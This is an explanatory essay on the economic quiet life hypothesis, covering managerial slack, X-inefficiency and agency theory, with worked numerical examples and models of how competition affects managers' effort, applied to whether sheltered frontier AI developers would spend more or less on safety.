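# The quiet life hypothesis: managerial slack in firms sheltered from competition, and what it implies for safety spending by AI developers

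## What is the quiet life hypothesis?

The quiet life hypothesis is the idea, in economics, that managers whose firms face little competition give up some profit for an easier life by doing less to cut costs, putting off difficult decisions and avoiding conflict. It bears on whether frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, would make their systems safer if a few of them came to earn large profits with little competition. A company without close rivals can afford to test for longer and to hold back a product that looks dangerous. But if the hypothesis is right, its managers may instead put little effort into safety.

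The profit at issue is a rent, or income beyond what it takes to keep capital and people in their present use. For example, a company might own the only bridge and earn 20 per cent a year, when its investors would leave their money in for 8. The other 12 percentage points are rent. In the textbook account, a firm earns a rent by selling less than competitors would and charging more. McKenzie and Lee (2008), in *In Defense of Monopoly*, object that this account takes the product as given, though people often create products in the hope of unusual profit. So a rent doesn't prove waste, and its effects depend a good deal on who decides how to spend it.

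Economists often measure how sheltered a market is with the Herfindahl index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. Four firms with 25 per cent each give an HHI of 2,500, three firms with 70, 20 and 10 per cent give 5,400, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The index measures concentration, which is only a rough guide to competitive pressure, since two firms can compete hard and ten can collude.

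### Hicks's argument

The phrase comes from the British economist John Hicks, whose survey of the theory of monopoly opened Econometrica's *Volume 3, Issue 1* (1935). "The best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life", Hicks wrote, and the reasoning that leads up to the sentence is more exact than the sentence. At the most profitable output, the revenue from one more unit (marginal revenue) just equals the cost of making it (marginal cost). On the units just either side of that point, revenue and cost still nearly cancel, so a small miss costs very little. If the firm misses the best output by d units, the profit it loses is roughly

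½ × (slope of marginal cost − slope of marginal revenue) × d²

and a miss half as large costs only a quarter as much.

A monopolist who can charge 100 minus the number of units sold, and whose units cost 20 each to make, earns the highest profit, 1,600, by selling 40 units at 60 each. At 36 units, 10 per cent fewer, profit is still 1,584, or 1 per cent less. Closing that gap takes market studies, repricing and arguments with the sales staff. Hicks called such burdens subjective costs and thought they could well outweigh the small gain. He also conjectured that people in monopoly positions will often be people whose subjective costs rise sharply.

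This argument is narrower than its fame suggests, because it applies to the choice of output and not to wasted cost. If the same monopolist lets its unit cost rise by a tenth, from 20 to 22, profit falls to 1,521 even after the firm adjusts its output. That is a loss of about 5 per cent, and it grows roughly in proportion to the waste, so the flat top of the profit curve does not explain why a manager would tolerate high costs. Nor does the flat top set monopolists apart, since a competitive firm whose marginal cost rises with output has one too. A more likely difference is that a firm with a rent can forgo some profit and survive, whereas a competitive firm that does so may fail.

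Alchian and Kessel (1962), in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*, pointed out that Hicks's conclusion does not follow from the theory in the survey, and they did not think the cushion would justify it either. Someone who could run a lazy monopoly better stands to gain by buying it, so competition in the capital market should leave monopolies with managers as alert as those at other firms. They allowed an exception for advantages that nobody can sell, such as those of the singer Bing Crosby.

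They attributed slack in monopolies to political limits on profit. The state protects most monopolies and also watches their profits. A utility that may not keep earnings above a set return loses nothing by spending the excess on thick rugs and idle secretaries, and even a large unregulated company like General Motors has reason to fear looking too profitable. On this view, a sheltered firm that could keep all its profits would have no special reason to be lax.

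### Owners, managers and slack

The capital-market argument holds only if owners, or would-be owners, notice bad management and act on it. That is hard in a large company because shareholders own the firm but hired managers run it, an arrangement known as the separation of ownership from control. A pension fund with a thousandth of the shares receives a thousandth of what its scrutiny saves, so it has little reason to scrutinise.

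This creates an agency problem, the conflict that arises when managers make decisions with owners' money and the owners cannot fully observe or control them. A chief executive who knows that a plant should close but dreads facing the workforce can tell the board that the plant needs one more year. Managerial slack is the gap between what a firm achieves and what it could achieve if its managers fully served its owners. If closing the plant would save 5 million a year, the slack from keeping it open is 5 million a year.

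Hicks's argument did not depend on an agency problem. His monopolist could own the firm outright, and an owner who works less gives up his own profit. The agency problem makes the hypothesis more worrying because managers can then enjoy the quiet life at the owners' expense.

### Leibenstein and X-inefficiency

Interest in slack inside firms grew out of a puzzle about monopoly. In standard theory, a monopoly does harm by misallocating resources. It sells too little at too high a price, so some customers who would have paid more than the product costs to make go without. Arnold Harberger measured that harm for the United States in a 1954 article, later reprinted as Harberger (2009), *Monopoly and Resource Allocation*. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs*, he put it at no more than a thirteenth of one per cent of national income, or about $1.40 a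 head, and admitted that he was amazed. A later thesis, *An Estimation of the "Welfare Losses"*, objected that his data covered only a sample of manufacturing corporations for 1924 to 1928.

Better data would probably not have made the estimated loss much larger, because it is small largely as a result of the arithmetic. The loss is half the price gap multiplied by the shortfall in quantity, scaled by the share of the economy that monopolists hold. In *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966), Harvey Leibenstein used figures he considered enormous. He assumed that monopolised industries produced half of national output, that their prices were 20 per cent too high, and that customers bought 1.5 per cent less for each 1 per cent added to the price. The loss came to 1.5 per cent of output. With a price gap of 8 per cent, which Leibenstein took to be nearer the actual estimates, it falls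 to about a quarter of 1 per cent. The loss shrinks with the square of the price gap, just as lost profit shrinks with the square of the distance from the top of Hicks's profit curve when that distance is small.

All such calculations assume that every firm, monopolist or not, already produces as cheaply as it can. Leibenstein dropped this assumption and used the term "X-inefficiency" for producing at a higher cost than the available inputs and techniques require. For example, a factory is X-inefficient if it produces a third less than another with the same machines and staff. According to *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency* (Frantz, 2018), the X stood for a cause that was still unknown.

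Waste of this kind raises the cost of every unit a firm makes, so even a small amount adds up. Leibenstein supposed that a third of industries are monopolised and that weak pressure raises their costs by 0.3 per cent. The economy would then lose 0.1 per cent of output, slightly more than Harberger's whole estimate. Managers under real pressure could very likely find savings of that size.

Leibenstein's evidence suggested savings many times larger. The International Labour Organization had sent productivity missions to factories in Asia and Israel, where the advisers changed plant layouts, work methods and pay without adding capital. Unit costs often fell by more than 25 per cent. The saving was 43 per cent in an Israeli refrigerator assembly shop and 5 per cent in a Thai cigarette works. In Egypt, workers at one oil refinery for years produced nearly twice as much per head as workers at another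 less than half a mile away. New managers then began to raise output at the weaker refinery with the same workforce.

These cases show that firms can run far below their best. They are much weaker evidence about monopoly, because none of them compares a sheltered firm with a similar one under pressure, and Leibenstein conceded that nobody had shown the firms to be representative. The advisers also brought knowledge, so it is hard to credit the gains to effort. The most telling cases are some plants in India and Pakistan where advisers returned a year or more later and found that managers had gone back to the old methods. Those managers knew the better methods and had used them, but dropped them once nobody was pressing them.

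Leibenstein argued that such behaviour is possible because employment contracts specify pay far more precisely than work, nobody knows exactly how much output a given set of inputs can yield, and firms cannot simply buy some inputs, such as good management. People therefore have discretion over how hard they try. Where competition is light, he argued, many will give up some performance in return for less pressure and better relations with colleagues. Avoiding conflict with colleagues is as much a part of this trade-off as working less, and it matters more than working less in decisions that set one group in a company against another.

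Frantz counted about 300 empirical studies that had followed by 2018. In those he reviewed, most of which were about banks, firms produced on average about 20 per cent less than the best performers could have with the same inputs. Frantz, who advocates the theory, notes that the researchers rarely tested its psychological causes. They measured how far firms fell short of the best performers and inferred the motive.

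### Stigler's objection

The sharpest attack came from George Stigler, in a 1976 article with the mocking title "The Xistence of X-Efficiency". Stigler argued that when a firm's staff work less hard than they could, the firm produces fewer goods but more leisure, so an economist who counts only the goods mistakes the leisure for waste. Israel Kirzner, in a comment on Leibenstein printed in Rizzo (1979), *Time, Uncertainty, and Disequilibrium*, applied the same argument to whole firms. He argued that a firm that has not organised itself to motivate its workers has chosen one technology over another, and that nobody can call the choice inefficient without knowing all its costs. Alchian and Kessel had already described the monopolist's pleasant offices and shorter hours as income taken in kind.

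Stigler accepted that people also make plain mistakes, but he wrote that until economists have a theory of error, waste "is not a useful economic concept". Koskela, Ballard and Bølviken (2023) quote this passage in *Waste* and object that Stigler treated the amount of waste as negligible without offering evidence. His view prevailed anyway. Michael Perelman, in his history of the dispute, *Retrospectives* (2011), attributed its success to "brilliance and bluster".

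Leibenstein (1978), in *X-Inefficiency Xists*, answered that X-inefficiency came from incomplete contracts, discretion over effort, and people who do not maximise anything, rather than from ignorance or error. He had also argued that if economists count everything people do as maximising their satisfaction, the word "maximising" becomes uninformative. That is a fair point, but it leaves the two sides disputing a definition.

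A better reply to Stigler is that even if slack gives the manager leisure, owners and customers pay for it. In the earlier example, slack that raises the cost of a unit from 20 to 22 cuts the owners' profit from 1,600 to 1,521 and raises the price from 60 to 61. If the slack is a fixed expense, such as a grander head office, the price doesn't change and the owners bear the whole cost. The manager's gain may also be smaller than the cost. As Alchian and Kessel observed, a dollar that someone can spend only through the firm is worth less to that person than a dollar in hand. An executive might prefer 60,000 dollars in cash to a 100,000-dollar office refit, in which case the refit loses 40,000 dollars of value even after counting the executive's enjoyment of it.

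Stigler's side has a good answer to part of this objection. If everyone knows that a job is easy, owners can offer less pay for it, so the manager gives up salary in exchange for the quiet life. The owners lose only where pay does not adjust, because they cannot see the slack or cannot replace the manager. The objection therefore depends on the agency problem, and it is weak for a firm whose manager is also its sole owner, though it still applies to the firm's customers.

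The dispute over whether to call managerial slack "waste" matters less for AI developers than it did for economists. Either way, money that has gone toward an easier life for managers cannot also pay for testing or security.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who invoke the quiet life hypothesis usually make three claims, each of which could be true without the next. The first is that sheltered firms are less efficient, meaning they produce at higher cost than similar firms under competitive pressure. This is harder to measure than it sounds, since a firm may hold a large market share because it is good at its work.

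The hypothesis also holds that managers' choices cause the high costs in sheltered firms. Those costs might instead come from old equipment, from a strong union that wins a share of the rent in wages, or from a cap on profit of the kind that Alchian and Kessel described. The useful evidence on this point comes from cases where the pressure on managers changes while the rest of the business stays the same.

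The remaining claim is that managers choose ease. They might instead prefer a bigger firm (empire building), more staff and perquisites than the work requires (expense preference), or a cause they admire. A company whose managers had any of these preferences would also show slack, and from outside its costs might look the same as those of a company whose managers chose ease.

This last claim may matter most for safety spending. A manager who wants peace will tend to avoid work that brings delay and quarrels with colleagues, and postponing a profitable model brings both. But a manager who spends the rent on prestige or a favoured cause might fund a large safety laboratory, and might do so more freely the less competition the firm faced.

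## What do managers do when nobody presses them?

Ease is only one of the things managers might want. *Theories of the Firm*, Machlup's (1967) presidential address to the American Economic Association, listed about two dozen candidates, including sales, staff, a chauffeur, research, patriotic causes and free time. Machlup argued that managers can pursue such things when they have no urgent worries about earnings, which requires that new firms are unlikely to enter the market and that no existing rival is expanding fast enough to take the firm's customers. Under strong competition, even a manager who cares only about salary has to aim for the highest profit, because anything less would put the firm and the salary at risk.

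Managers with this freedom still cannot simply take the excess profit for themselves. Mueller pointed out in *Power and Profit in Hierarchical Organisations* that reported profit belongs to the shareholders, so managers have to take their share in forms that look like ordinary operating costs. Rival theories of what managers want are therefore mostly theories of how they spend the firm's money, and an outsider can sometimes tell the theories apart by looking at what the firm buys, builds and pays.

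### Sales and growth

William Baumol proposed in 1958 that managers of large firms care more about sales than about profit. He based his article, later reprinted as Baumol (1972), *On the Theory of Oligopoly*, on what he called his "rather spotty observation" of American companies. He argued that managers' pay and the range of activities they control depend directly on the size of the firm, and that falling sales drive away customers, retailers and lenders.

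The exact form of Baumol's theory came out of an argument with the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. According to *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)* (Chirat, 2020), Galbraith complained that Baumol's draft contradicted itself, because its businessmen cared about sales when they set prices and about profit when they invested. Baumol replied that businessmen try to maximize sales as long as profit does not fall below an acceptable minimum.

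The monopolist in the earlier example makes a profit of at most 1,600, by selling 40 units at 60 each. If its owners will accept a profit of 1,575, a manager who wants to maximize revenue will sell 45 units at 55. The owners lose a little, but customers buy more at a lower price, so this kind of slack partly undoes the usual harm of monopoly.

Maximising sales also changes how a firm's prices respond to costs. Suppose fixed overheads rise by 9. A manager who maximises profit leaves the price at 60, because the most profitable output has not changed. A manager who maximises sales must still earn the owners 1,575, and so cuts output to 44 units and raises the price to 56. Baumol described such a firm as having a "reserve of unclaimed profits" to draw on when costs rise.

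Robin Marris (1963, 1964) replaced the level of sales with the growth of the firm's capital as the manager's goal. To pay for growth, a manager keeps more of the earnings in the firm and pays lower dividends than the owners would choose. In Koutsoyiannis's (1975) account of the model, the skill of the existing management team limits growth, and so does the manager's wish to keep the job, which rules out reckless finance. Marris also counted the risk of takeover as a constraint. The need for profits to pay for growth limits it further, to some extent.

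Both theories depend on the claim that managers' pay is tied more closely to firm size than to profit, and the early evidence for this was mixed. According to *Executive Compensation and Firm Size*, studies from 1962, 1974 and 1984 supported Baumol, while Lewellen and Huntsman concluded in 1970 that profit was the main influence on executive pay. Even a strong correlation between size and pay would not prove the claim, because larger firms may need more able managers and pay more to get them.

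### Staff, perquisites and spare cash

In Oliver Williamson's version, expense preference, managers like having subordinates, good offices and generous expense accounts, so the firm need not grow at all. Williamson (1972) built this preference into a formal model of the firm, in which managers weigh it against profit. If managers behave this way, head-office costs should swell when profits are high and fall quickly when profits disappear, with little change on the factory floor.

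Williamson later gave the idea less weight. His *Microanalytic Business History* credits the historian Alfred Chandler with showing how large American companies had reorganised themselves into separate divisions under a general office. That office compares the divisions' results and moves cash to where it earns most, much as investors would. It is reasonable to expect less slack among division heads as a result. The case is weaker for the people in the general office, since no higher office compares their results with anyone else's.

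Michael Jensen worried about such managers in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), which defines free cash flow as the cash left over once a firm has funded every project that earns at least its cost of capital. Suppose a company takes in 100 million, its investors could earn 8 per cent elsewhere, and the projects that return at least 8 per cent use up 60 million, leaving 40 million of free cash flow. If the managers put that 40 million into a venture that returns 5 per cent a year for ever, the investment is worth only 25 million.

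Jensen expected managers to spend spare cash on growth instead of paying it out to shareholders, because payouts would shrink the resources they control and force them to ask investors for more money later. Growth also creates the senior posts that firms need if they reward middle managers with promotion. Firms with large rents are the most prone to this spending, since they generate the most spare cash and face the least pressure from competitors.

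The main evidence came from the American oil industry, where the windfall had little to do with good management. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, after which demand fell and the industry needed to shrink. In 1984 the ten largest companies still had cash flows of 48.5 billion dollars. They kept exploring heavily, although Jensen cited estimates that each dollar spent yielded finds worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. They also bought companies outside the oil industry. Mobil acquired the retailer Marcor, and Exxon acquired Reliance Electric and the office-equipment maker Vydec. Jensen counted these purchases among the least successful of the decade, though he attributed this partly to bad luck.

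Share prices tended to drop when oil companies announced more exploration between 1975 and 1981, so investors doubted the spending even before the oil price fell. When Phillips, Unocal and Arco later cut their spending and paid out cash, the first two under threat of takeover, their shareholders gained between 20 and 35 per cent of the companies' market value.

The waste is clearer than the motive for it. Jensen took the exploration as a sign that managers like to spend on growth, but he also observed that people resist cutbacks, which threaten their careers. A manager who keeps drilling to avoid dismissing the geologists is enjoying the quiet life. The acquisitions are better evidence of empire building, because a manager who wanted to avoid trouble would not buy a chain of shops.

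Jensen's remedy was debt. A company that borrows heavily and hands the proceeds to shareholders has to pay interest every year or face bankruptcy, so its managers have less to spend as they please.

### When owners cannot keep the profit

In all these accounts, the manager spends money that the owners would rather have. Alchian and Kessel dealt with firms whose owners are not free to keep that money, because the state caps or watches their profits. Spending on comfort then costs the owners little or nothing, and people buy more of what is cheap, so such firms will have better offices even if their owners and managers have the same tastes as everyone else.

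Besides fine carpets, Alchian and Kessel expected such firms to offer generous benefits and secure jobs, to cut wages less in bad times, and to give more to education, science and charity. They also expected the firms to expand too little, since the owners could not keep the extra profit from a new plant that succeeded but would bear the loss from one that failed. The indulgence should stop when profits fall below the cap, because each wasted dollar then comes out of the owners' income again. Profits may fall that far during inflation, for example, if costs rise faster than the prices the regulator allows.

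Gary Becker, commenting on Alchian and Kessel, suggested how to measure these hidden gains. Suppose capital normally earns 5 per cent, and a firm with 100 dollars of capital could earn 10 dollars a year. A regulator limits its profit to 5 dollars, and whoever controls it takes another 3 dollars' worth in comfort and prestige. A buyer who values both the profit and these benefits would pay 160 dollars, because 8 dollars is 5 per cent of 160. The money profit is then only about 3 per cent of the price, and the gap of about 2 percentage points from the normal return measures the income taken in kind. This method works only if the right to run the firm is freely for sale.

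Alchian and Kessel tested one prediction, about prejudice. An employer who turns away a good applicant out of dislike normally loses profit, but loses less or none where profit is capped. In a sample of 352 graduates of Harvard Business School, 36 per cent were Jewish. Among those working in transport, communications, utilities and finance, which they classed as relatively monopolised, the share was below 18 per cent, and the odds of so low a figure by chance were less than 1 in 2,000. The result fits their argument that managers of sheltered firms may indulge their likes and dislikes, but Jewish graduates may also have avoided these fields for other reasons, and the test did not examine whether such managers also choose an easier life.

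Machlup suspected that some rather serious departures from maximizing profit came from managers "bursting with social responsibility", who spend the gains from weak competition on causes they consider worthy. Economists would class such a cause as a managerial amenity, something managers enjoy having the firm pay for, whether or not it does any good. Machlup saw no way to predict which causes managers would choose or how much they would spend.

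### Ease and caution

A manager who wants ease in Hicks's sense is recognisable mainly by inaction. The firm opens and closes few plants, leaves prices and suppliers alone, and settles wage claims generously to avoid a fight.

Managers who fear for their careers can behave in a similar way. A project with an equal chance of gaining 30 million and losing 20 million gains 5 million on average, so a shareholder with small stakes in a hundred companies would want the firm to go ahead. The chief executive may turn it down because their job, and perhaps most of their savings, depend on that one company. Chirat recounts Galbraith's related point that managers of large corporations can lose their independence if the firm makes a loss, while most of an unusually high profit goes to other people.

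In *Playing it Safe*, Gormley and Matsa (2014) proposed using acquisitions to distinguish managers who avoid risk from managers who avoid effort. Buying a company is hard work, so managers who want an easy life should do less of it. Cautious managers may do more, and will favour steady businesses in other industries that bring in cash when the main business has a bad year. To separate caution from empire building, Gormley and Matsa looked at which firms did the buying. Empire builders should buy most when their firm has plenty of cash and little debt, while cautious managers should buy most when their firm is at risk of distress and they own a lot of its stock. After US states made hostile takeovers harder, acquisitions followed the pattern expected of cautious managers.

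The distinction is less clear in practice, as they acknowledged. Turning down a risky project takes no effort, so it could reflect either motive, and a manager may work hard to make the firm safe so that the job is easier later. But the right remedy depends on the motive. Debt restrains a manager who spends spare cash on growth, but it makes a manager who is afraid of risk more afraid. Giving managers more shares has the same drawback.

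### Telling the accounts apart

The table lists what an outsider would expect to see under each account. Some entries are inferences from the theory rather than predictions its author made.

| What managers want, or face | Wages | Plants | Acquisitions | Overheads | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales or growth | Executive pay follows size | Many openings | Many | Rise with size | Limited by fear of losing the job |
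| Staff and perquisites | High at head office | Little change | Few | High, and follow profit | Little change |
| Spending spare cash | Executive pay follows size | Openings that do not cover the cost of capital | Many, often in unrelated trades | High | Little debt |
| Ease | High, to avoid conflict | Few openings, few closures | Few | Slow to fall | Low through inaction |
| A safe career | No clear prediction | Few risky ones | More, in steadier industries | No clear prediction | Low by design, with more cash |
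| A cap on profit | Good benefits, secure jobs | Too few openings | No clear prediction | High, including charity | No clear prediction |

The overheads column is the least useful, since nearly every account predicts high overheads. Plants and acquisitions are more useful, because a sheltered firm that builds and buys very little is probably not run by an empire builder, whatever its costs. Wages help only when we know who receives them, since ease predicts generous pay throughout the firm, while expense preference predicts it mostly at head office.

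### Dividing a rent

Real managers will want several of these things at once. An invented example shows how a mixture of wants decides where the money goes. A firm has a rent of 100, and its owners insist on receiving 40. The manager divides the remaining 60 in proportion to how much he or she cares about each possible use. Profit above the owners' minimum has a weight of 1, ease 3, size 0 and a favoured cause 2. The weights add up to 6, so each use receives

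(its weight ÷ 6) × (rent − owners' minimum)

and the 60 divides into 10, 30, 0 and 20. The 30 for ease is not a payment to anyone. It is the cost of savings that the manager could have made and did not.

| | Rent 100, owners insist on 40 | Rent 120, owners insist on 40 | Rent 100, owners insist on 60 | Rent 120, owners insist on 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' minimum | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Profit above the minimum | 10 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 10 |
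| Ease | 30 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Size | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Favoured cause | 20 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 20 |

If the rent rises by 20 and the owners demand no more than before, half of the increase goes to ease, a third to the cause, and a sixth to the owners. If the rent stays at 100 and the owners raise their demand by 20, to 60, ease falls by 10 and the cause by 6.7. The owners receive only 16.7 more because the manager gives them less beyond the minimum.

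When both happen together, the owners take the whole increase and the cause receives 20, as it did at the start. So a larger rent does not by itself mean more money for any particular use. Where an extra dollar goes depends on the manager's weights and on how much of it the owners demand. If the owners' minimum stayed at 40, a manager with the weights for ease and the cause swapped would put half of the additional 20 into the cause. It therefore matters whether the people who run an AI developer regard safety work as a cause or as a chore.

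A legal cap on profit also changes the division, as Alchian and Kessel argued. Suppose a regulator forbids the firm to earn more than the 40 its owners insist on. The manager can no longer pass the extra 10 to the owners, so it is split between the other two uses, raising ease to 36 and the cause to 24.

The fixed proportions are the weakest part of the example. Machlup pointed out that such a division stays the same only if managers' willingness to trade one thing for another does not change as the money grows, and he doubted that this condition would hold. Ease probably won't keep its share, since there are only so many difficult decisions to avoid. If the manager wants no more than 30 of ease, then with a rent of 120 and a minimum of 40, the extra 20 is split between the owners and the cause, and the cause gets 13.3. The cause would then receive a third of the first 60 but two-thirds of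 the next 20, so the earlier share would not have predicted the later one.

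## Does theory say that competition reduces slack?

Economists have found it surprisingly difficult to prove that strong competition restrains managers, though Machlup took it for granted and most people would agree. The usual argument is that a competitive firm must be efficient to survive and a monopoly need not be. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, objects that this assumes firms care about survival instead of profit. The owners of a monopoly lose a dollar for every dollar their managers waste, just as other owners do. Jensen himself had argued with William Meckling in 1976 that slack should therefore be no worse in monopolies than in competitive firms, as Holmstrom and Tirole (1987) recount in *The Theory of the Firm*.

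Competition might reduce slack by letting owners see more of what their managers do, leaving managers less money to waste, making managers' effort worth more to owners, or making managers poorer. Economists have modeled each of these mechanisms, and in most cases a modest change in assumptions weakens or reverses the result.

### What a rival's results reveal

Farrell's 1983 paper *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor* gives an example in which a monopoly's owners want profit as much as any other owners do, but still tolerate slack. The firm can make its product with either of two techniques. Each is cheap with probability p, independently of the other. The manager can pick a technique at random, or investigate one and switch to the other if the first is expensive. Investigating takes effort s. The owners can see the production cost, but not whether the manager investigated.

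A manager who guesses ends up with low costs with probability p. A manager who searches fails only if both techniques are expensive, so searching raises the chance of low costs by p(1 − p). To make the search worthwhile, the owners have to pay more when costs are low (R₁) than when they are high (R₂). Farrell measured the manager's satisfaction by the logarithm of pay, which means that each doubling of pay adds the same amount. The cheapest contract that induces a search then satisfies

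p(1 − p) × log(R₁ ÷ R₂) = s

The contract as a whole must also be as attractive as the manager's outside pay, v. Together the two conditions give R₁ = v × e^(s/p) and R₂ = v × e^(−s/(1 − p)), where e is about 2.72, and the contract costs the owners on average

v × [p(2 − p) × e^(s/p) + (1 − p)² × e^(−s/(1 − p))]

If p and s are both one half, the manager receives 2.72 times the outside pay when costs are low and 0.37 times when they are high. The average is 2.13 times. If p is 0.1 and s is 1, the two payments are about 22,026 and 0.33 times the outside pay, and the average is 4,185 times. (Farrell's own figures, 2.12 and 4,180, are slightly lower, apparently because of rounding.)

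The second figure is so large because high costs are almost no evidence of shirking when cheap techniques are rare. A manager who searched would still have high costs 81 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for one who guessed. Searching improves the odds so little that only a very large reward makes it worthwhile, and a manager who dislikes risk also needs compensation for the gamble.

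Now suppose that a second firm chooses between the same two techniques and that its manager searches. If either technique has low costs, that manager will find it, and the first manager would also have found it by searching. So if the rival has low costs and the first firm has high costs, the first manager must have shirked. The first firm's owners can threaten a severe penalty for that outcome and pay a flat wage otherwise. A manager who searches never suffers the penalty, so the wage only has to compensate for the effort and equals v × e^s.

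| | p = 0.5, s = 0.5 | p = 0.1, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of low costs without a search | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of low costs with a search | 75% | 19% |
| Average pay needed at a monopoly, as a multiple of outside pay | 2.13 | 4,185 |
| Pay needed at one of two rival firms, as a multiple of outside pay | 1.65 | 2.72 |

If the manager's outside pay is 1 million, the monopoly's owners in the right-hand column should pay for a search only if low costs would add more than 46 billion to profit. The owners of a firm with a rival should pay for one if low costs would add more than about 19 million. The monopoly's owners are therefore right to let the manager guess, and the firm will sometimes produce at high cost even when a low-cost technique is available. This directly answers Jensen and Meckling, because both sets of owners want profit equally and only their information differs.

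Farrell acknowledged that a rival solves the problem completely only because the example is so simple. The managers must not collude, and they must be choosing among the same techniques, since results from a firm in an unrelated industry would reveal nothing. The penalty must also take away nearly all of a manager's pay, because a guessing manager in the right-hand column gets caught only 9 per cent of the time. Rasmusen describes the threat as dismissal. But in this model a dismissed manager who finds another job at the usual outside pay is no worse off than one who stayed and searched, so dismissal would deter shirking only if it also damaged the manager's prospects.

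The example requires a comparable firm, which need not be a competitor. Two railways in different countries could serve as yardsticks for each other even though they share no passengers. Competing for the same customers would not make two firms useful yardsticks if their technologies were quite different.

Companies don't often write such comparisons into contracts. Ivars (2026), in *Designing Managerial Incentives in Competitive Markets*, cites work by Gong and colleagues, who found that only about 25 per cent of sampled firms included relative performance in their incentive plans. Comparisons may still matter informally. Holmstrom and Tirole point out that managers work to build a reputation, and that rivals' results make a manager's ability easier to judge, which strengthens the incentive to work. Cuñat and Guadalupe (2005), in *How Does Product Market Competition Shape Incentive Contracts?*,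 report a finding by DeFond and Park that fits this account. In highly competitive industries, chief executives lost their jobs more often, and boards relied more on comparisons with other firms when dismissing them.

Rivals can also make a manager's work harder to judge. *Competition, Managerial Slack, and Corporate Governance* (Golan, Parlour and Rajan, 2015) presents a model in which competition obscures the link between what a manager does and what the firm produces, so it costs owners more to induce effort. For example, when a firm with several rivals loses sales, the cause may be a lazy manager or a competitor's good new product. Under some conditions in the model, more competition leads every firm to stop inducing high effort. A rival therefore helps owners only if its results explain more of the variation in the firm's performance than its actions add.

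### Lower prices and what managers want

Competition could also limit slack through prices, without anyone comparing managers. *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme* (Hart, 1983) models an industry in which owners run some firms and hired managers run the others. Production costs rise and fall together across the industry. The managers see those costs before deciding how hard to work, and their pay depends only on their own firm's profit.

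Suppose a product sells for 10 and costs 8 to make if the manager works hard, and the manager has to report a profit of 1 per unit. That leaves 1 per unit to waste. If the cost falls to 6 and the firm is a monopoly that keeps its price at 10, the manager can waste 3. But if the cost also falls to 6 for owner-run competitors, they will produce more, and the price will drop. If it drops to 8.50, customers get most of the saving and the manager can waste only 1.50.

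In Hart's model, more competition means a higher proportion of owner-run firms, so an industry of a hundred firms all run by hired managers would have no competition. The model also gives managers unusual preferences. They find it catastrophic to earn less than a certain minimum income and place no value on earning more. They therefore work just hard enough to reach the minimum, and have to work harder when prices fall.

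Scharfstein (1988), in *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, reversed Hart's result by giving the managers more ordinary preferences. When managers respond to money, competition can increase slack. Owners revise their managers' contracts when the market changes, and Hart's conclusion depends on how managers with the unusual preferences he assumed respond to the new terms. Scharfstein concluded that economists did not yet understand exactly how competition affects incentives. Holmstrom and Tirole, who had seen an earlier version of the paper, judged the literature similarly, writing that the idea that competition reduces slack "is not as easy to formalize as one might think".

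Scharfstein's assumption is probably more accurate for senior executives, who seem to care about bonuses. Hart's fits a manager who does just enough to satisfy the owners, like the businessmen in Baumol's theory, who have to earn an acceptable minimum profit. Companies may well employ both kinds, in which case more competition would make some managers work harder and others slacken.

A manager's taste for ease may also depend on income, because people with more money usually buy more of the things they enjoy. An executive who earns 5 million may gladly forgo a bonus of 300,000 to avoid a painful reorganisation, but would find the bonus much harder to refuse if competition cut their income to 500,000. *The Effects of Competition on Executive Behavior* (Hermalin, 1991) derives conditions under which competition does reduce slack. In some of these cases, competition has to lower the executive's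 expected income, and the executive has to want less ease when poorer.

Either condition can fail. Firms in a competitive industry may bid against one another for good managers and so make them richer, in which case the same reasoning predicts more slack. The reasoning also applies to grand offices or a favoured cause, which an executive who feels poorer might give up. Hermalin divided the influence of competition on executives into four effects and found that each could go either way, so theory does not guarantee that competition reduces slack. Hermalin also showed that when shareholders have more bargaining power, slack can both shrink and respond more strongly to competition. Competition may therefore do less to reduce slack in firms whose owners cannot restrain their managers than in firms whose owners are already strong.

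### Fear of failure and the value of effort

The survival argument is sound in Machlup's version, where managers keep the firm efficient because their salaries depend on its survival. In *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition*, Schmidt (1997) considered two effects of competition on managers' effort. Rivals make closure more likely, which encourages effort, but they also reduce the firm's profits, which may leave the owners with less to gain from paying for effort.

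An invented example shows how the balance can change direction twice. The manager dislikes working hard as much as losing 10, and values keeping the job at 40. The bonus needed to make the manager work hard is 10, minus 40 times the amount by which hard work raises the chance that the firm stays open.

| Number of rivals | Profit that effort adds | Reduction in the risk of closure | Bonus the manager needs | Do the owners pay it? |
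|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | None | 10 | No |
| 1 | 7 | 10 percentage points | 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 15 percentage points | 4 | No |

The monopoly's manager does not fear closure, so motivating them with a bonus would cost the owners too much. With one rival, the manager fears closure enough to work for a bonus the owners can afford. With four rivals, an even smaller bonus would be enough, but effort adds so little profit that the owners would not pay it. Schmidt found the same pattern in a simple case, where effort rises as the first competitors join a monopoly and eventually falls when competition becomes too intense. Schmidt also identified conditions under which more competition always reduces slack, but they do not always hold. Managers fear closure less if they expect investors to cover the firm's losses.

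Cuñat and Guadalupe explain that competition also has two opposing effects on the profit that effort adds. When customers switch easily, a firm that cuts its costs can take many of them from its rivals, so effort is worth more. But strong competition lowers prices, so each customer brings in less money and effort is worth less. Schmidt's result therefore depends partly on how easily customers switch.

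The answer can also depend on how the manager is paid. Metcalf and Simpson (2009), in *Competition, Contracts, and Innovation*, assumed that owners can motivate a manager only with a fixed share of all profit. If an improvement would add 10 to profit but take effort that the manager values at 5, the manager needs a half share to make it worthwhile. A monopoly that already earns 100 would have to give the manager 55 of its new profit of 110, so its owners are better off without the improvement. A competitive firm that earns 8 would give the manager 9 of its new profit of 18, and its owners would gain 1.

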